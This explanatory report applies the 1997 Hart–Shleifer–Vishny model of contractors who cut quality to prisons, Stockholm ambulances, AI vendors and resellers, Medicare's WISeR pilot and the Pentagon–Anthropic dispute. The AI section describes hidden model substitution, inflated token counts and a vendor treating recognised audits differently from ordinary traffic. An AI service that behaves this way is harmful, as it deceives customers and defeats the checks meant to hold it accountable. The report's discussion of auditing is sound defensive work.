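# Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model of contractors who cut quality, applied to outsourcing to AI

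## Why does a private contractor cut quality, according to the model?

Governments can run prisons, schools, refuse collection and ambulances themselves or pay companies to do it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models that choice. It explains why private contractors are usually cheaper, why the savings can lower quality, and which services a government does better to provide itself. The model grew out of the theory of incomplete contracts, for which Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. It was developed with prisons in mind, but a firm or public agency that buys work from an AI company also pays for quality that it cannot fully specify. How well the model applies to such a buyer depends on which of its assumptions still hold.

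### What the contract leaves open

An incomplete contract does not say what must happen in every situation that may arise. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) observes that all real contracts are vague in places and omit things that turn out to matter. Somebody then has to decide what the contract leaves open. Economists use the term "residual control rights" for the right to decide how to use an asset when the contract does not settle the question. Hart treats owning an asset as holding that right.

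Even a carefully drafted prison contract can leave a lot unspecified. When Hart and colleagues wrote, the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons in the United States, had 463 standards for adult institutions that a contract could adopt. The food standards specify calories and the time between meals. But the standard on physical force permits it as a last resort for self-defence, preventing escapes and a few similar purposes, which leaves a great deal to the guard's judgement. New officers must have 120 hours of training in their first year, but the standards say little about how good the training or the officers should be. A company that holds the residual control rights over a prison can therefore hire cheaper and less able guards without breaching its contract. Under in-house provision, the government owns the prison and employs the people who run it, so a warden would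 need the government's permission to do the same.

Economists call this kind of quality non-contractible, meaning that it matters to the buyer but nobody can write it into a contract that a court could enforce. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see how good the guards are and how much the company has saved, but cannot prove either to an outsider such as a judge. The quality is observable but not verifiable. If it were verifiable, ownership would make no difference, because the government could put the same demands into a company's contract or a warden's terms of employment and get the same result.

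### Two kinds of effort

The model has one buyer, the government, and one manager, who runs the prison either as its owner or as a public employee. The two are at least partly locked in to each other: the government has no other prison to use and the prison has no other customer. They start by agreeing on a basic service at a fixed price. The manager then works on two sorts of idea:

- Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it also lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the government.
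- Effort i goes into improving the service. It yields a gain β(i), after deducting what the improvement costs to carry out.

The effort costs the manager e + i. Neither idea breaches the contract. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, calls the cost-cutting investment "quality-shading", a convenient name for any cut in non-contractible quality that saves money within the letter of the contract. In later work with John Moore, Hart used "shading" differently, to mean retaliation by a party who feels short-changed.

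Once the ideas exist, the two sides renegotiate and split the gains equally. The size of those gains depends on what each side could get without a new agreement, which depends on who owns the prison.

A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without anyone's consent, and does so because the manager keeps the whole saving, c(e), while the government bears the whole loss of quality, b(e). But the government has no duty to pay for a quality improvement that isn't in the contract, so the manager withholds it until they agree on a price, and gets half of its value, β(i).

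If the government owns the prison, both ideas need its approval, and the bargaining covers the whole package, c(e) − b(e) + β(i). The manager may get less than half of that, because the government could hire someone else to carry out the ideas. Hart and colleagues use a number λ, between 0 and 1, for the share of the gains that the government would lose by replacing the manager. At λ = 1 the manager is irreplaceable and gets half. At λ = ½ the government can keep half the gains without the manager, the two bargain over the rest, and the manager gets a quarter. This is a case of hold-up, which means using the other side's dependence to extract better terms after the deal is made. The manager is exposed to it because they have already spent the effort by the time they bargain.

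The manager foresees all this and works only until one more unit of effort brings in one more unit of reward. Write c′(e) for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise b′(e) and β′(i). The first-best, meaning the effort levels that would maximise the total surplus if a contract could fix them, then compares with the two forms of ownership as follows:

- First-best: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1
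- Private ownership: c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1
- Public ownership: (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The private owner's condition omits the damage term b′(e) because the damage falls on somebody else and nothing in the later bargaining makes the owner pay for it. The owner therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs, even if he is honest and knows about the harm. The public employee takes the damage into account, since the government will share only what is left after subtracting it. But the employee receives at most half the value of any idea, and so puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. The private owner also puts too little effort into improving quality, though never less than the employee.

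In the model, the two sides bargain efficiently, and Hart and colleagues assume that a further cost cut never destroys more value than it saves. The waste arises before they bargain because, as Hart puts it in the Nobel lecture, the private provider has too strong an incentive to develop ideas that save money and reduce quality. Some of those ideas are worth using once they exist, but were not worth the effort of finding.

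### A worked example

Suppose effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) = 4√e and does b(e) = e/2 of damage to quality, while effort i on improvements adds β(i) = 4√i in value. The private owner sets c′(e) = 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4, a saving of 8 and damage of 2. The socially best level satisfies 2/√e − ½ = 1, so e is about 1.78. For improvements, the owner sets half of 2/√i equal to 1, which gives i = 1, although the best level is 4. The same steps for a public employee give the remaining rows. Surplus is the gain over the basic service minus the manager's effort.

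| Arrangement | e | i | Cost saving | Net quality change | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 1.78 | 4 | 5.33 | +7.11 | 6.67 |
| Private ownership | 4 | 1 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| Public ownership, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 3.20 | +3.68 | 5.24 |
| Public ownership, λ = ½ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.78 | +1.90 | 3.23 |

Public ownership does slightly better than private ownership when the employee is irreplaceable and much worse when λ is one half. The two do equally well when λ is about 0.92, so with these numbers in-house provision is better only if the government would lose nearly all of an employee's improvements by losing the employee. Private ownership falls short of the first-best by 1.67, of which only 0.67 comes from excessive cost cutting and the other 1 comes from improvements that the owner never develops.

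Quality is +2 under the private contractor, compared with +3.68 under the irreplaceable employee and +1.90 under the replaceable one. The contractor's cost cutting does more damage than either employee's, but the contractor can still deliver better service than the replaceable employee, because that employee has so little reason to improve anything.

The curvature assumptions that Hart and colleagues list cannot all hold for every level of e. The extra saving from effort has to shrink towards zero as e rises, while the extra damage cannot shrink and cannot exceed the extra saving. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out any damage. The example meets them for any e up to 16, and nobody in it chooses more than 4.

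### When each form of ownership wins

Private ownership is better when cost cutting does little harm to quality (Proposition 3 of the paper), as Hart and colleagues think is the case for refuse collection. If cost cutting does no harm in the example, so that b(e) is zero, the surplus under private ownership rises to 7, compared with 6 for an irreplaceable public employee. Private ownership is also better when there is little scope for cost cutting and the employee is at least partly replaceable, because then only improvements matter and the contractor has more reason to make them. Hart and colleagues also favour private weapons makers, even though a bad weapon could do great damage, because the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters a great deal.

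The conditions for public ownership are more demanding (Proposition 4). The harm from cost cutting must nearly cancel the saving, and either the employee must be close to irreplaceable or quality improvements must not matter much. Serious harm alone is not enough, because a contractor who cuts quality may make up for it with better ideas. On this reasoning, the paper argues cautiously against private prisons and more firmly against private armed forces and a private foreign service.

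In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower (Proposition 5). An outsider would therefore find that a contractor is cheaper even where contracting out is a mistake.

These results assume a government that acts in the public interest. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because the future owner of a prison can pay a larger bribe than a future warden with no job security. A politician who trades public jobs for votes will privatise too little.

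They also assume that the contractor faces no rivals once the work is under way. At the opposite extreme, people buy the service directly, can judge its quality and can easily switch providers. A contractor who cuts quality then has to lower its price, and one who improves quality can charge more, so private supply reaches the first-best outcome. Competition can work even when the government pays. Hart and colleagues thought the case for school vouchers was strong for this reason, and the case for private hospitals weaker, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. If the government does the buying and can switch between contractors, the advantage of private supply is less clear, since the government could switch between public managers too. Bidding before the contract begins does not solve the problem, because the lowest bid may come from the company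 that plans to cut quality the most.

### Evidence from prisons

Hart and colleagues reported that private prisons were perhaps 10 per cent cheaper per prisoner than public ones. They traced most of the gap to labour, which accounts for two-thirds of the cost. Public guards earned roughly 15 per cent more than private ones. They had no systematic evidence on quality, only a few cases. In one, the state of Tennessee compared a private prison with two public ones. Over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 incidents of force, against 4 and 6. The state played these figures down because the prisons may have differed in what they reported, and it rated all three highly.

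The other case was a detention centre in New Jersey that the company Esmor ran for the US immigration service. Esmor won the contract with a much lower bid than its rivals, partly because it assumed lower wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract turned out to allow. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The hiring is a clear case of quality shading. But Esmor also breached the contract by giving its guards less training than it required, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce the terms. The model leaves out breaches of this kind.

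This evidence was thin even at the time. In *Private and Public Prisons* (1996), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed five studies from different states and could draw no conclusion about cost or quality. GAO reported that in the Tennessee comparison the private prison cost $35.39 per inmate per day and the two public ones cost $34.90 and $35.45, so the saving that the model predicts did not appear there.

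In *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, Mukherjee (2021) had much better data, covering 26,593 prison sentences in Mississippi that began between 1996 and 2004. Private and public prisons held different kinds of inmate, so a plain comparison could mislead. Mukherjee instead used the timing of private prison openings, expansions and closures. The state filled new private beds within two weeks, so whether an inmate went to a private prison depended partly on timing unrelated to the inmate. Inmates sent to private prisons served about 90 days longer, which used up about 48 per cent of the savings expected from private contracting. Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase or decrease.

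The likely cause of the longer stays was disciplinary citations, which count against inmates when they apply for parole. In private prisons, 46 per cent of inmates received at least one, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points after controlling for the inmates' characteristics, but could not use the timing method for this part of the analysis. Poorly paid guards and harsh conditions might lead to more citations, and private prison guards in Mississippi earned $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 in public prisons. However, the state also paid the companies for each occupied bed, which gave them a reason to keep inmates longer regardless of the effect on quality. The study is therefore good evidence that contractors respond to the incentives in their contracts, but only indirect evidence that they cut quality to save money.

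### Evidence from ambulances

The closest test of the model comes from Stockholm, where private and public ambulances worked side by side. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied about 1.1 million call-outs from 2009 to 2016. Dispatchers sent whichever suitable ambulance was near and free, regardless of who owned it, so patients and companies could not choose each other. The study compared people who had called from the same area of roughly 190 by 140 metres, where chance largely decided whether a private or public ambulance came. The two groups of patients were almost identical on 36 characteristics measured beforehand, such as age and past diagnoses.

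The contracts set targets for response times, with fines for slow crews. The private companies' crews set off 8 seconds sooner after a call and reached the patient about a minute sooner. None of the contracts covered patient survival. The share of patients who died within three years of the call was 0.42 percentage points higher for the private companies, on a base of 31 per cent, which comes to about 420 additional deaths a year.

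Much of the difference seems to come from decisions crews made at the patient's side. Private crews recognised fewer cases of heart disease and stroke, and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to leave the patient at home, which public crews did about 10 per cent of the time. The extra deaths were mainly among patients the crews had not taken to hospital. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute this to staffing. Every ambulance had to carry a specialist nurse, but the contracts did not specify how experienced or rested the nurse should be. Private staff worked longer hours, earned at least 7 per cent less per hour, and left their jobs more often. An hour of service cost €93.9 when private and €116.7 when public. On the study's figures, outsourcing saved up to €6.2 million a year, while even a very conservative valuation of the lost years of life came to €10 million.

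This is close to what the model predicts, including the cheaper staff, but it is one service in one city. The way the county wrote its tenders may also be partly to blame, and a follow-up project, IFN's *Procure Better*, is examining whether stricter requirements can close the gap. By contrast, Bergman and colleagues (2016) found lower mortality in private Swedish nursing homes than in public ones. Knutsson and Tyrefors, who cite that study, suggest that choice could explain the difference, since people who call an ambulance can't choose which one comes.

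## Do AI vendors cut quality that their customers cannot check?

Writing on AI has mostly borrowed from the wider theory of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies that theory to AI systems whose designers cannot fully specify their goals. No published study seems to apply the 1997 model itself to companies that sell AI, so the comparison below is this report's own. The simplest case is a firm that buys access to a language model at a fixed price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word).

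### What the vendor can save

The AI vendor owns the model and the computers that run it, so it holds the residual control rights. It can save money by sending requests to a smaller model, or by running the same model at lower numerical precision (quantization), which takes less memory and computing time. The vendor keeps the saving, c(e), and the customer bears the loss of quality, b(e). Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that a price fixed in advance gives the vendor a reason to use the cheaper model, and that the customer cannot see which one ran. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that any payment that depends only on how long the service runs gives the vendor the same reason, because its income is the same with either model and only its costs differ.

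*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts serving either a smaller model or a less precise one as model substitution. The two can differ in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 framework. A vendor that serves a different model breaches any contract that names the model, much as Esmor breached its contract by skimping on training. Lowering precision is quality shading in the strict sense if the contract doesn't mention precision.

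Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model applies less well to cuts in reasoning. Many AI models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for those tokens too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) leaves reasoning effort out of its audits because a reseller that bills by the token makes no extra profit by reducing it. A vendor that charges a flat subscription does save money by reducing it, since the vendor pays for the reasoning and collects nothing more for it. Billing by the token instead gives vendors a reason to overstate the count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models of the time produced 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer.

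Sun and colleagues calculate a vendor's extra profit by multiplying the reported tokens by the advertised model's unit cost, then subtracting the real tokens multiplied by the unit cost of the model that ran. They add a similar term for calls to outside tools. Suppose a vendor generates 10,000 tokens, reports 12,000, and uses a model that costs half as much per token as the advertised one. Its extra profit equals the cost of 7,000 tokens from the advertised model, with 2,000 coming from the false count and 5,000 from the cheaper model. The formula describes a risk and is not evidence that any vendor has cheated this way.

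### What audits have found

Most of the evidence concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where those companies do not sell. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, where an endpoint is one model offered by one reseller. They sent each endpoint a set of questions and used a fingerprinting tool to match the answers to those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the answers from "GPT-5" resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

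Two of the 11 don't look like cost cutting, because they matched a larger model than the advertised one, which would save the reseller nothing. The tool also raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 3 per cent in their own controlled test, but *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on 5 of 16 genuine endpoints with the same tool.

The loss of quality can be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. This was the largest loss in the study, but it may have had some cause other than substitution, because the fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three resellers. In another case the fingerprint pointed to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in place of GPT-4o-mini. The small model did much worse on competition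 mathematics (3.3 per cent against 14.4) but almost as well on graduate-level science questions (42.9 against 44.6), so a customer who tested only with the science questions could miss the substitution.

KBF, Fang and colleagues' method, uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model tends to give the same answer to such a question each time, even a wrong one, while other models give different answers. The first set of audits used 105 to 681 questions per model. Once the questions exist, auditing even GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, costs only about $0.67. In controlled tests KBF caught all 155 substitutions that could make commercial sense and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. It then flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold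 as Claude models, the most expensive in that sample, where a reseller has the most to gain from substitution. Neither study drew a random sample of resellers, so their rates of 46 and 25 per cent are not estimates for the whole market.

Detection is harder when a reseller swaps only some of the requests. For KBF to catch a swap 95 per cent of the time, the reseller had to divert 15 to 34 per cent of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55 per cent to a model of similar class. Lower precision is even harder to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four open models from their less precise versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A vendor that recognises an audit can also treat it differently from ordinary traffic, so passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one.

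But the damage from lower precision was also mostly small. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge at full precision and 77.8 per cent at lower precision. If that is typical, the loss of quality, b(e), is small compared with the saving, c(e), and under the 1997 model the cut would be a good reason to buy from a private vendor. But averages may hide rarer and larger failures. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven services that host DeepSeek models and found little relation between how far a service departed from the original model and its score on science questions. However, services with occasional severe departures tended to do worse on long command-line tasks, possibly because one bad step can spoil the whole task, although seven services are too few to be sure.

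Honest vendors' outputs can differ too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same model, and attributed them to quantization and low-level software. Wu and colleagues say that the way a server groups requests can also change the output, and that one cannot tell from the text alone which cause is responsible or whether the change was intended. No AI company had officially acknowledged misreporting its model when Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues discussed the problem in *Clause for Concern*.

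The reseller audits also use the official service as their baseline. If OpenAI or Google quietly lowered the quality of its own service, a baseline measured afterwards would be lower too, and the resellers would look no worse by comparison. The audits are therefore good evidence that quality can drop unseen in the resale market, but they reveal hardly anything about the large vendors.

### Hidden quality and unverifiable quality

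The 1997 model assumes that the buyer can observe quality but can't prove it to a court. The buyer of an AI service often can't observe quality at all, so this is the first place where the model fits badly. Any single bad answer might come from a cheaper AI model or from the ordinary randomness of a good one. Economists call this a hidden-action problem, or moral hazard.

The government in the 1997 model gains nothing by measuring quality better for its own use, but an AI customer who measures better learns something new. If an outsider can repeat the measurement, as with a standard set of questions and a statistical threshold, the customer can also write it into the contract. That part of quality then becomes contractible, so it matters less who owns the AI model.

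Customers will not be able to measure every aspect of quality. A law firm may see that an AI's summaries have become less careful but have no way to prove it, and Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model applies to this case without change. Hidden cuts also weaken the bargaining that their model relies on, because a customer cannot negotiate over a change it hasn't noticed.

### Paying for results

A customer can discourage quality cuts by tying payment to a quality test. Suppose the better model succeeds at a task with probability p and costs c_H to run, while the cheaper one succeeds with probability q and costs c_L. If the customer pays w for each success and nothing for a failure, the vendor's expected profit per task is pw − c_H with the better model and qw − c_L with the cheaper one. The vendor prefers the better model only if w is at least (c_H − c_L)/(p − q).

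Paying a vendor enough to make it use the better model can be expensive. Velasevic and colleagues use results for two older Claude models on 50 software tasks. Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent and cost about 3.4 times as much to run as Sonnet 3.7, which solved 50 per cent. On these figures, the smallest payment that would make the vendor use Opus averages about 3.9 times the cost of running it. The payment has to be this high because the customer can tell little from the result of one task about which model did it. It can be lower if it depends on the results of a series of tasks.

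Customers can also reduce the premium by paying for a second opinion only when a cheap first check suggests that it is worthwhile. A customer buying computer code might see whether it compiles before deciding whether to hire a human reviewer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out the best contract of this kind for 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. The free check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the paid check was a human judgement of whether it was better than a reference answer from GPT-4.

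In the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further. The customer sends short answers to the human judge and pays $0.47 for each one that beats the reference. The vendor profits most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The customer's expected gain is $1.00 per answer after payments and inspection costs, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without a second opinion. These amounts depend on the assumption that each winning answer is worth $2 to the customer.

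The cost of inspection can also use up the whole gain from a better model. In an example from Saig and colleagues, the better model costs 1 to run and produces a result worth 2, so the customer and vendor together gain 1 from using it. If the free check reveals nothing and the paid one also costs 1, the customer ends up with zero and has no reason to prefer the better model.

### Proving which model ran

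The technical remedy is verifiable inference, which lets a customer check what the vendor's computers did. The version that needs less computing power relies on trusted hardware, a protected area of the chip that can certify which software and model it is running. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model, the first word of an answer took 9 to 16 per cent longer to arrive. The number of tokens per second fell by 15 per cent for a single request but by only 3 per cent with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a vendor operates. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the vendor, and the vendor has to agree to take part.

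Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the vendor publishes a sealed commitment to its exact model and settings. After each answer, a background program proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match the commitment, without revealing the model. Producing one proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof of that size takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor. An earlier system that proved the whole computation needed 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes just to process the prompt.

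With the default settings for spot checks, a vendor could do just under half of the computation wrongly and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources. Either technique would let a customer detect model substitution and prove it in court. Neither shows whether the answer is good, so a vendor that openly commits to a mediocre model would still pass.

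A firm that wants certainty can bring the work in-house by running an open model on its own machines. Wu and colleagues report that the smallest installation recommended for running Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, on long inputs has 16 graphics processors.

### Does easy switching protect customers?

Hart and colleagues found that competition prevents contractors from cutting quality when customers can judge quality and switch freely. AI customers can switch easily because many services accept requests in the same format, so changing vendor may mean changing one web address in a program. Hold-up by the vendor is therefore less of a worry than it is for a government with only one prison to use. Easy switching should also reward vendors for improvements that customers can see.

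Quality is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues traced 17 shadow APIs to 187 academic papers, so even researchers, who are better placed than most to test a model, used services whose source they could not verify. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so they had little reputation to lose, and four of the services had closed by the time the study appeared. Price gives customers some guidance. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, Fang and colleagues flagged five of the cheaper versions and one of the more expensive ones. But a customer who sees only the prices cannot tell a bargain from a substitute model, just as a government cannot tell from the lowest bid for a prison whether the contractor will cut quality.

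The customer's freedom to leave can undo even a contract that pays for quality. Velasevic and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the customer pays per success and leaves after the first one. The vendor collects a single payment whichever model it uses, and with the Claude figures above, reaching that success would cost it almost three times as much with Opus as with Sonnet. In the second, the customer pays a bonus only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure. The vendor never collects the bonus, so it has no reason to pay for the better model.

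Their solution is for the customer to pay the vendor a fixed sum on leaving, provided that the record of successes and failures is at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one. The sum has to be large enough to work whenever the customer leaves, so it is larger than it would be with a known end date, and an honest vendor with bad luck may go unpaid. The customer also needs enough bargaining power to get such terms. A small customer who buys at list price lacks that power and depends on somebody else to run the audits and publish the results. At $0.67 an audit, that would be cheap, and customers could then switch vendors to punish the substitutions that audits can detect.

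## What happens when governments hand public tasks to AI vendors?

When a government buys a poor AI service, much of the harm can fall on people who did not choose the vendor and cannot switch, whereas a company that buys one mostly harms itself and can change vendors. Two American cases from 2026 test the 1997 model under these conditions. In the first, companies review requests for medical treatment and earn money only when they refuse them. The second is a dispute over who decides what the military may do with an AI model, and it does not involve cost cutting.

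### How WISeR pays its reviewers

Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally let doctors treat patients without advance approval. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, doctors there must now either get approval in advance or have the claim reviewed afterwards and risk not being paid. One technology company in each state reviews the requests and claims, and CMS encourages it to use AI. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that these procedures attract fraud and waste and can injure patients who do not need them. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

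Private companies processed Medicare claims long before WISeR. As GAO notes in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), those contractors are health insurers, and CMS pays them what their reviews cost. The WISeR companies instead get a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, the payment for each refusal that stands comes to:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality adjustment

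The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on that treatment in the area. The discount is the share of claims that the older contractors already rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality adjustment depends on how accurate and prompt the company is. For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 10 per cent, a refusal earns the company $225 before any quality deduction, while an approval earns it nothing.

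CMS lists the protections for patients in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. The company gets nothing if it reverses a refusal when the doctor resubmits the request, or if an appeal succeeds. It gets only one payment per patient and treatment, and it bears the cost of every further review, so a careless refusal can cost it money. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

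These protections have gaps. The clinicians work for the company. A doctor can resubmit a request at any time, but can appeal only after giving the treatment without approval and having the claim rejected. If the doctor and patient give up, the company keeps its payment. Low quality scores also reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which obtained CMS's reporting guide through a lawsuit. A company with 1,000 valid refusals that lost the full 10 per cent could make up the money with 112 wrongful refusals of the same value, if nobody overturned them. This calculation ignores the cost of the reviews and the risk of expulsion, which may worry a company more than the penalty does.

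### Delays and refusals

CMS expected decisions within three days. In the records that it won, EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS had noticed the delays early. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which the agency challenged four of the six companies between January and March:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
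- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment.
- Virtix, in Washington state, had drawn complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions".

CMS later demanded a corrective plan from Virtix as well, for missing the three-day deadline, the law firm Parker Poe reported in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

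Genzeon and Zyter blamed start-up problems, which they said they had largely fixed. Haste is a plausible explanation, since Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Companies also earn nothing from unanswered requests, so the backlogs look more like the result of thin staffing or poor preparation than a plan to refuse care. Doctors in Ohio told CMS of patients crying in pain while they waited. Hospitals in an April survey of 16 in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two.

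The number of refusals is harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, by contrast, said in slides for the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it was approving about 80 per cent of cases. A high refusal rate could come from a company trying to increase its payments, from doctors asking for treatments that Medicare doesn't cover, or from faulty paperwork. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to review a sample of the cases again.

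### Did patients lose care they needed?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services*, they compared monthly use of the targeted treatments in the six states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of the other targeted treatments fell about 20 per cent. Use of some treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that the reviews caused the fall.

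Part of the effect soon wore off. Injections were down about 21 per cent in the first quarter but only 9 per cent in the second, while the other treatments were down 21 per cent and then 18 per cent. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the companies may have worked through their backlogs, which would mean that some of the missing treatments were only delayed.

The study cannot distinguish needless care from needed care, as Neprash stresses. It counts treatments and does not follow the patients who went without. It also can't isolate the effect of the payment formula, because all six states got advance approval, AI-assisted reviewers and payment by refusal at the same time. Spending on a treatment falls whether the refusal was right or wrong, so the result fits both a program that worked as CMS intended and one that was a mistake. The Stockholm ambulance study avoided this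 problem by counting deaths. A similar test of WISeR would follow patients' pain, mobility and later hospital visits.

### How well the model fits WISeR

Part of WISeR fits Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model closely. A company can hire fewer reviewers, test its software less or leave calls unanswered, and keep all the money it saves. CMS can easily prove whether a letter went out on time, and most of its known demands concerned late or missing letters. But whether a patient with an unusual back problem needed an injection is a matter of clinical judgement, which a contract can describe only in general terms. The Stockholm ambulance contracts had the same weakness.

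The payment for refusals does not fit the model. The 1997 contractor cuts its own costs and keeps the whole saving, while a WISeR company cuts Medicare's costs and gets at most a quarter. Suppose that effort d spent on finding grounds for refusal averts spending of s(d) and does harm of h(d) to patients. Leaving out the discount and the quality adjustment, the two conditions are:

- Best for society: s′(d) − h′(d) = 1
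- Best for the company: ¼s′(d) = 1

The company therefore puts too much effort into refusals only if the extra harm exceeds three quarters of the extra saving. Below that point, it puts too little effort into finding waste. The contractor in the 1997 model, by contrast, cuts too much whenever cutting does any harm.

That makes WISeR look safer than an ordinary contract, but Hart and colleagues also assume that a cut never destroys more value than it saves, which isn't always true of refusing a treatment. If a patient loses $3,000 worth of health by going without a $1,000 treatment, the company still earns $225, because the share that CMS pays doesn't depend on the harm. Protection therefore has to come from clinicians, audits and appeals. WISeR resembles the Mississippi prisons in this respect, because the state paid for each occupied bed.

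Private insurers did the older reviews, so WISeR did not move the work from public employees to a private company. It mainly changed the payment rule and how many treatments needed approval in advance. CMS could keep the companies and their software but remove the reward for refusing treatments by paying a fixed fee for each accurate decision. The companies would then have less reason to look for waste, and CMS would still have to judge accuracy.

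### Who decides how the military uses a model?

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

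The Pentagon made two designations against Anthropic under separate legal powers, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August Judge Rita Lin found one unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military and contractors doing Pentagon work therefore still face limits on using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge, Press Rundown reported in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*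 (2026).

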